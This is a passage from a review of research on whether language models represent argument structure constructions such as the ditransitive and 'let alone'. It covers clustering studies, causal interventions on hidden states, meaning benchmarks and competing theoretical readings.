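| Probability of "with" in the causative pattern ("filled the glass with water") | 84.4% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Probability of "way" in "fought his way to the top" | 32.1% | 62.8% | 84.8% |
| Probability of "at" in "He kicked at the ball" | 10.7% | 19.1% | 43.4% |
| Probability of the noun in new phrases like "day upon day" | 17.7% | 81.3% | 94.4% |

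The last row is the most impressive, because these phrases never occurred in the 100-million-word model's training text. The model must have learned that the two nouns match, although a general tendency to repeat nearby words could help. The three rows above it concern argument structure constructions, but each depends on a fixed word. A model could often predict "with" after "filled the glass" from the verb alone.

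*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) used DAS to change hidden states in a small model trained on 100 million words of BabyLM text. Directions learned on questions had an average effect of 10.6 on other questions and 6.2 on topicalization, while those learned on topicalization had effects of 9.8 on topicalization and 7.8 on questions. So a partly shared mechanism can develop from an amount of text comparable to the language a child is exposed to. With 10 million words of training text, the effects were only about 3, although children show some sensitivity to these constructions by 18 months.

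### Interventions on argument structure

Nearly all the evidence from changing hidden states concerns filler-gap constructions and agreement. The main exception is the dative alternation. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou and colleagues made use of priming, the tendency to repeat a recently encountered sentence pattern. As in their classifier test, they took Llama 2's hidden state at a verb that follows several sentences of one version, averaged over ten such contexts. They then added this average to the hidden state of a different verb, in a sentence with no context before it, and calculated the model's preference for the prepositional version:

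$$\text{Preference}=\frac{p(\text{prepositional})}{p(\text{prepositional})+p(\text{ditransitive})}$$

From layer 15 of 40 onward, vectors from prepositional contexts raised this preference for all 22 verbs, and vectors from ditransitive contexts lowered it. The verb receiving the vector was always different from the verb in the context the vector came from, so verb repetition can't explain the result. The later layers use the vector, but it might encode only that "to" is likely to appear, rather than a construction.

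At layer 10, both kinds of vector often pushed the preference in the same direction. Yet Zhou and colleagues' classifier had succeeded from layer 5, so for several layers the distinction could be decoded, but adding the vectors to a new sentence didn't have the expected effect. This is the clearest example in research on argument structure of a decodable feature that the model may not use. It isn't conclusive, because the early layers might use the information only in combination with the hidden states of other tokens, which the researchers left unchanged.

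They also found a direction that encodes how strongly the context verb prefers each version. Reversing a verb's value along this direction reversed the relationship between its preference and its effect on the new sentence, and giving every verb the same value removed it. These edits worked from layer 5, so the verb's preference affected the model's choice at earlier layers than the context's sentence pattern did. Llama 2, at least, therefore uses the verb information that may explain Rakshit and Goldberg's tiers.

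The added vectors reproduce only part of ordinary priming. When a model reads real context sentences, a surprising combination, such as a ditransitive with a verb that prefers "to", primes more strongly than an expected one. With the added vectors, the verb's preference had the opposite influence. The surprise effect must therefore involve more than adding one vector at the verb.

Other work comes close to argument structure without testing it this way:

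- *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes swaps between prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same prompt with "actor". The most effective position for the swap moves from the subject to the last token in later layers. This tracks how the model retrieves the right noun for a passive, but both prompts have the same constructions.
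- Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, changed how often verbs appeared in competing patterns during extra training. This is causal evidence about how models learn which patterns a verb resists, not about which hidden states they use.
- *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) confirms that dative priming also affects the text models generate, without any change to hidden states.

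No published study appears to have swapped hidden states between the four constructions in the card-sorting task. Li and colleagues' clusters consist of averages over all the tokens in a sentence, which the model never computes, so a researcher could not replace one average with another directly. To move a sentence from one cluster towards another, a researcher could instead add the difference between the two clusters' centres to the hidden state of every token, which would shift the sentence's average by the same amount.

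In RoBERTa, for example, one could mask the verb in "She gave her the book" and, at a middle layer, add the caused-motion centre minus the ditransitive centre. If the later layers use the distinction, "put" should become more likely relative to "gave". Because caused-motion sentences are also longer, the test would need a control that instead adds the difference between long and short sentences of one construction.

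## Whether a cluster amounts to a pairing of form and meaning

A construction pairs a form with a meaning, so even tight clusters of ditransitives and resultatives are only part of the evidence that a model has learned them. The full argument has four premises, and most clustering studies leave at least one unstated:

1. Grouping: sentences with the same construction lie closer together in the model's hidden states than sentences with different constructions.
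2. Words: the particular words in the sentences don't explain the grouping.
3. Surface form: sentence length, a preposition in a fixed place and similar cues don't explain it either.
4. Meaning: the grouping reflects what the construction means.
5. Therefore, the model has learned the construction.

The premise about surface form can't exclude every difference in form, because form is part of a construction. English caused-motion sentences always include an expression of a path, so a model that groups sentences by whether they include one is responding to the construction. The premise should exclude only features that a sentence could lose without changing its construction, such as having exactly seven words or containing "onto".

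A model's hidden state could also contain both the form and the meaning of a construction without any connection between them. In the ditransitive "Chris gave Linda the pencil", the model could get the idea of transfer from "gave" and the two objects from the word order. If the model has paired form and meaning, the form should contribute the idea of transfer even when the verb doesn't, as with the made-up verb in "She mooped him something".

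Each type of study has a different weak point:

| Type of study | Weakest premise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting template sentences by construction or verb | Surface form | Length and the number of names identify the construction |
| Layer profiles with sentences from GPT-4 | Surface form | Word count and the fourth word identify it |
| Layer profiles with sentences from fiction | Grouping | Probes succeed, but the clusters overlap heavily |
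| Random verbs in fixed patterns | Meaning | The vector for "gave" also reflects its usual syntax |
| Dative sentences ranked by preference | Words | Verbs and recipients differ between tiers |
| Swapping hidden states in filler-gap sentences | Meaning | Form alone can determine the next word |
| Person-like and place-like readings of "London" | Grouping | The study measured features of one word, not clusters |

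Combining the strongest result for each premise wouldn't complete the argument, because the results come from different models and constructions. The premise about meaning is the hardest to test using only distances between hidden states, so researchers have tested what models infer from a sentence.

### Who received the gift?

*CxMP*, a benchmark by Miyu Oba and Saku Sugawara, tests nine constructions, including the ditransitive, caused-motion and resultative. Each item has a sentence followed by two possible continuations. After "Anna bought Beth a gift", for example, a model should give "The one who received the gift is Beth" a higher probability than the same continuation with "Anna". Other items test who gave the gift or swap the two names, so a model can't do well by always choosing the same name. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

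Models trained on the small BabyLM corpora scored close to chance. RoBERTa's base version reached 57.3% and its large version 67.4%, while a Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 54.4%. In the Pythia family, scores on most of the argument structure constructions began to rise only at about 1.4 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 still scored poorly on some constructions at 70 billion parameters, while GPT-5 got most of them right. GPT-5's result is probably inflated, because a version of GPT-5 wrote the sentences and a language model then removed items whose intended answer it rejected.

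Oba and Sugawara also replaced the content words with pseudowords in four constructions. Llama 3.1's scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. They fell less for the two constructions whose sentences contain a preposition, probably because the remaining small words helped. Oba and Sugawara contrast this result with a 2006 experiment by Edward Kako, in which people judged the meanings of sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". But Kako's participants did a different task, so the comparison can't show how large the gap between people and models is.

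The benchmark tests roles more than it tests what each construction means. In the ditransitive, caused-motion and resultative items, the subject always gives something to the other person, moves them or changes them. The continuation supplies the word "received" or "moved", so the model doesn't need to distinguish a transfer from a motion. A model that couldn't tell these three constructions apart could still get a perfect score by learning that the subject acts on the other person.

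The conative items are better in this respect. "She kicked at the ball" leaves open whether she hit it, while "She kicked the ball" doesn't, and the benchmark uses sentences of both kinds. But these items also have the least reliable answers. When three native speakers judged each item, the majority chose the intended answer for only 68% of the conative items, compared with at least 97% for every other construction. Pythia's conative scores didn't improve with model size, but that result is hard to interpret when the labels are so uncertain.

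### Tiny rocks and huge ones

In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested meaning more directly. They studied "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", which rank two things on a scale. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift.

A model might prefer "easier" simply because it has learned that tiny rocks are light. To control for this, the researchers compared each sentence with a version that has "or" in place of "let alone". For a sentence $S$, the preference for the right continuation is

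$$\Delta(S)=\log p(\text{easier}\mid S)-\log p(\text{harder}\mid S)$$

where the two probabilities are those of "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and the same continuation with "harder". The model gets the item right if $\Delta$ is larger with "let alone" than with "or". Suppose "easier" is four times as probable as "harder" after "or", and nine times as probable after "let alone". The preference rises from 1.39 to 2.20, so the answer counts as correct. If the ratio is four to one in both cases, the model gets no credit for its knowledge of rocks.

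Separate tests of form checked whether models disfavoured sentences such as "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", which lacks the negative that "let alone" needs. The scores below are averages over the four constructions for some of the 36 models tested. Chance is 50% in both columns. The Ettin models come in two designs, one trained to fill gaps in text and one to predict the next word.

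| Model | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 84.9% | 49.6% |
| RoBERTa, base | 94.9% | 52.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 87.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-2, smallest | 99.3% | 61.7% |
| Ettin, gap-filling, 68 million parameters | 92.9% | 32.0% |
| Ettin, gap-filling, 400 million parameters | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Ettin, next-word, 1 billion parameters | 91.1% | 92.2% |

Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters did no better than chance on meaning, and those trained on a human-scale amount of text all failed. Pythia with 12 billion parameters did best, at 96.5%. The smallest Ettin model scored 32%, well below chance. The phrases shifted its predictions the wrong way about two times in three, so it responded to them without having learned what they imply.

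Scivetti and colleagues also reversed the order of the rocks, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which absurdly implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. The largest Pythia model still tended to shift towards the implied answer, although less reliably. This is good evidence that it had connected "let alone" with a meaning, because knowledge of rocks would have favoured the opposite answer.

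### Form first, meaning later

Both projects followed models through training and found that the models learned form before meaning. Scores for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on BLiMP's grammaticality tests levelled off after about 50 billion tokens, with roughly 80% of the phenomena solved. *CxMP* scores kept rising until training ended at 4 to 5 trillion tokens. In between, the models relied on shortcuts, such as picking the same name whether the question was who gave the gift or who received it.

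In the largest Pythia model, scores on the form of "let alone" and related constructions peaked long before scores on their meaning. Gains in meaning correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations between objects, but hardly correlated with gains in form. Part of the delay may therefore come from learning about the world rather than learning the construction.

Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that the tests of form and meaning also draw on different parts of grammar, and the meaning test may be harder. Rejecting "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" requires knowing where "let alone" can occur, while the meaning test also requires understanding a second sentence. Form may therefore seem to come first partly because its test is easier. Even so, the scores show that a model can do very well on a construction's form while failing a reasonable test of its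 meaning.

### What the scores imply about clusters

A model that passes a meaning test must connect form and meaning somewhere in its computations, but not necessarily in the clusters. One part of a hidden state could separate the constructions while another carries the inference. A model that fails the test may still have the meaning in its hidden states. In the "promised Mary to leave" sentences, Lu and colleagues' probes often recovered who leaves even when the model answered wrongly. A small model's hidden states might also encode that Beth got a gift even if the model can't correctly complete "The one who received the gift is".

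But failure makes it harder to infer meaning from a cluster. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which produced many of the clustering results, scored close to 50% on "let alone" and its relatives. Pythia-1.4B, the model in which Rakshit and Goldberg found graded separation between the two dative versions, scored 56.9%. These phrases are much rarer than the ditransitive, so the models might understand the ditransitive but not these phrases.

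Rakshit and Goldberg found the same order of tiers in Pythia models as small as 70 million parameters, but Pythia models below about 1.4 billion parameters were near chance on questions about who gives and who receives in a ditransitive. Graded separation therefore appears in models that show little sign of understanding even these roles. Unless the wording of the questions explains those failures, the separation is weak evidence that the representations are "infused" with meaning.

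Pythia's saved copies from training would allow a better test. For each copy, a researcher could measure how well ditransitives separate from look-alikes such as "Sam called Pat a fool", and test whether the model infers a transfer from "Sam baked Pat a cake". If the separation is complete long before the inference appears, form is enough to produce the separation. If both improve together, meaning may be contributing to the separation, although general improvement in the model could also explain the pattern.

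### The constructionist reading

Goldberg's *Usage-based constructionist approaches and large language models* defines a construction as an "emergent cluster of lossy (imperfect) memory traces" that align because they share form, function and context. "Lossy" means that the traces lack some of the original detail. If this definition is right, a model that has learned the ditransitive should represent related examples as a cluster rather than store a rule in one place. Researchers have found something like this.

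The theory also explains how a pattern could get its meaning from text. "Give" is the verb in roughly half of all ditransitives, so its meaning becomes associated with the pattern and carries over to other verbs. This is why "She baked him something" implies that she meant him to have it. Similarly, "make" accounts for about 40% of uses of the "way" construction, which implies that someone creates a path. This account predicts Li and colleagues' finding that random verbs in ditransitives lie close to "gave". The strong association between "give" and the ditransitive confounds their experiment, but Goldberg considers it the source of the construction's meaning.

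Weissweiler and colleagues add that a model's failure to follow a strict rule may reflect humanlike knowledge. One benchmark expects a model that has learned "Jane gave the cake to John" to produce a formal representation of "Jane gave John the cake". But speakers choose between these versions according to the verb and the context, so the benchmark treats a set of preferences as a rule. This defence works less well for failures of meaning. Flexible grammar wouldn't explain why a model can't identify who received the cake, and Weissweiler and colleagues cite evidence that models struggle with the meaning of caused motion.

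Goldberg's best evidence for meaning comes from behaviour. In March 2023, GPT-4 correctly explained "she sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", where the verb alone doesn't describe moving anything. Goldberg doubts that the training text spelled out the interpretation, but this is questionable. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* calls almost the same sentence a "famous instance" of caused motion, and linguists who discuss famous examples usually explain them. Newer and less famous sentences would make a better test. In that paper's trial of the sentence on the translation program DeepL, the German, Italian and Turkish versions all lost the idea that the sneeze removed the foam.

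### The lexicalist reading

In *Lexical Approaches to Argument Structure*, Müller and Wechsler (2014) argue for storing this information with the verb. The lexical rule that adds a result to "nibble" in "The rabbit nibbled the carrot smooth" applies to many verbs, and the resulting versions all have the same argument structure.

A lexicalist should therefore expect resultatives with different verbs to form a cluster, because the lexical rule makes their verbs alike. Hidden states fit this account well, since BERT computes different vectors for "baked" in "Sam baked a cake" and "Sam baked Pat a cake", much as a lexicalist assigns the verb a different argument structure in each. If the second vector is closer to the vector for "gave", a lexical rule could explain this as easily as a meaningful sentence pattern could.

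Müller and Wechsler show that the distribution of words reveals little about whether a sentence pattern has a meaning of its own. In the German clause "dass er ihn leer fischt" (literally "that he it empty fishes"), the fishing causes something to become empty. This causal meaning could come from the sentence pattern, from a lexical rule that adds it to "fischt", or from an unpronounced verb. Word counts can't distinguish these analyses, because all three have the same words in the same order. Similarly, "give", "tell", "send", "offer" and "show" are unusually common in the ditransitive, which shows that the verbs in this pattern tend to involve transfer, but not whether that meaning is stored with the pattern or with the verbs.

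This argument applies to a language model's training text, which contains words but no analyses. It doesn't automatically apply to the hidden states, because a model could organise the information in one way even if the text would have supported another. A researcher would still need to know what a lexical rule looks like in a vector, and neither theory specifies that.

Against lexicalism, Goldberg (2013) argues that some idioms restrict modifiers or inflection in ways that don't belong to any single verb. Lexicalists can still accept that some phrases have stored meanings. Müller and Wechsler accept meaningful patterns such as "student after student", and object only to replacing verbs' argument structures with them. Studies of "day to day" and similar phrases therefore can't favour either side, however clearly the pattern separates from its look-alikes.

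### The deflationary reading

The simplest explanation of the clusters is that a model learns which words and kinds of word occur in which order, and represents sentences with similar orders close together. This fits much of the evidence. Models learn form before meaning, small models can master form without meaning, and word counts alone would separate many of the test sentences.

A model could also form a cluster for a pattern with no clear function, like some that Dunn's algorithm extracted. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues give the example of a preposition followed by "the" and a location ("on the site"), a pattern that speakers would recognise but may not store as a unit.

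The deflationary reading does not easily explain the inferences that the largest Pythia model draws from "let alone", especially those that contradict what rocks are like. A defender could call these distributional regularities too, since the model learned them from text, but if the regularities include which conclusions follow from a sentence, the reading differs little from saying that the model has learned some of the meaning. It is more useful as a claim that particular clusters depend on form and would stay the same without the meaning.

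### Could a clustering result decide between them?

A theory that fits every possible result gains little support from any of them. In *Can Construction Grammar Be Proven Wrong?*, Cappelle (2024) raises this problem for constructions and asks whether evidence could show that any given proposed construction doesn't exist. The main example is the English verb-particle pattern, as in "She picked up the keys". Cappelle finds that experiments can't verify the general pattern, but argues that linguistic reasoning can still justify believing in it. Cappelle also proposes a test of the whole theory, designed to show that speakers also know some patterns purely as forms.

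Goldberg's discussion of the same pattern suggests how constructionists might resist such a result. The linguist Ray Jackendoff considers the verb-particle pattern a form with no general function. Goldberg sees no reason to call it meaningless, because people reuse forms for several purposes, just as they use one word in several senses. This is reasonable for words, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a constructionist can say that a cluster with no single function has several.

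GPT-2 scored 99.3% on form and 61.7% on meaning, so it seems to have learned almost only form. These scores show that a learner can pick up this kind of knowledge from text, but they can't refute construction grammar, because that is a theory about people.

The three readings make similar predictions about most clustering results:

| Possible result | Constructionist | Lexicalist | Deflationary |
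|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitives with different verbs group together | Expected | Expected, since their verbs have the same argument structure | Expected, since they share a form |
| Sentences group by verb instead | Possible, since people also store verb-specific patterns | Expected | Possible |
| Clusters form long before the model passes meaning tests | Possible, if meaning takes more examples | Possible | Expected |
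| Ditransitives lie closer to differently worded sentences about transfer than to look-alikes | Expected | Expected | Not expected |

Only the last result would clearly count against one of the readings. A researcher could test whether "Sam baked Pat a cake" lies closer to "Linda received a pencil from Chris" than "Sam called Pat a fool" does. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* proposes a similar comparison between "The more papers we write, the more fun we have" and "When we write more papers, we have more fun". The test would need many nouns and verbs, because cakes and pencils are both things people give, and fools aren't. A positive result would be consistent with both the constructionist and lexicalist readings, since the ditransitive sentence describes a transfer under either one.

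Looking for the meaning of transfer in a particular token wouldn't separate those two readings either. A lexicalist might expect to find it at the verb and a constructionist across the whole clause, but the verb's hidden state in BERT draws on the whole sentence, so it could reflect transfer on either account.

A comparison using German nouns is more promising. Müller and Wechsler point out that "das Totschießen" ("the shooting dead") keeps its resultative meaning although it doesn't mention who gets shot. If the meaning belonged to a pattern of subject, verb, object and result, it should disappear when most of the pattern is missing. A lexicalist would expect the noun's hidden state to resemble those of full resultative sentences, while a proponent of a strict phrasal account would not. Constructionists could still explain a resemblance by adding a construction for such nouns. A model could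 also learn the resemblance from the shared words "tot" and "schießen", so the experiment would need resultatives and non-resultatives built from the same verbs.
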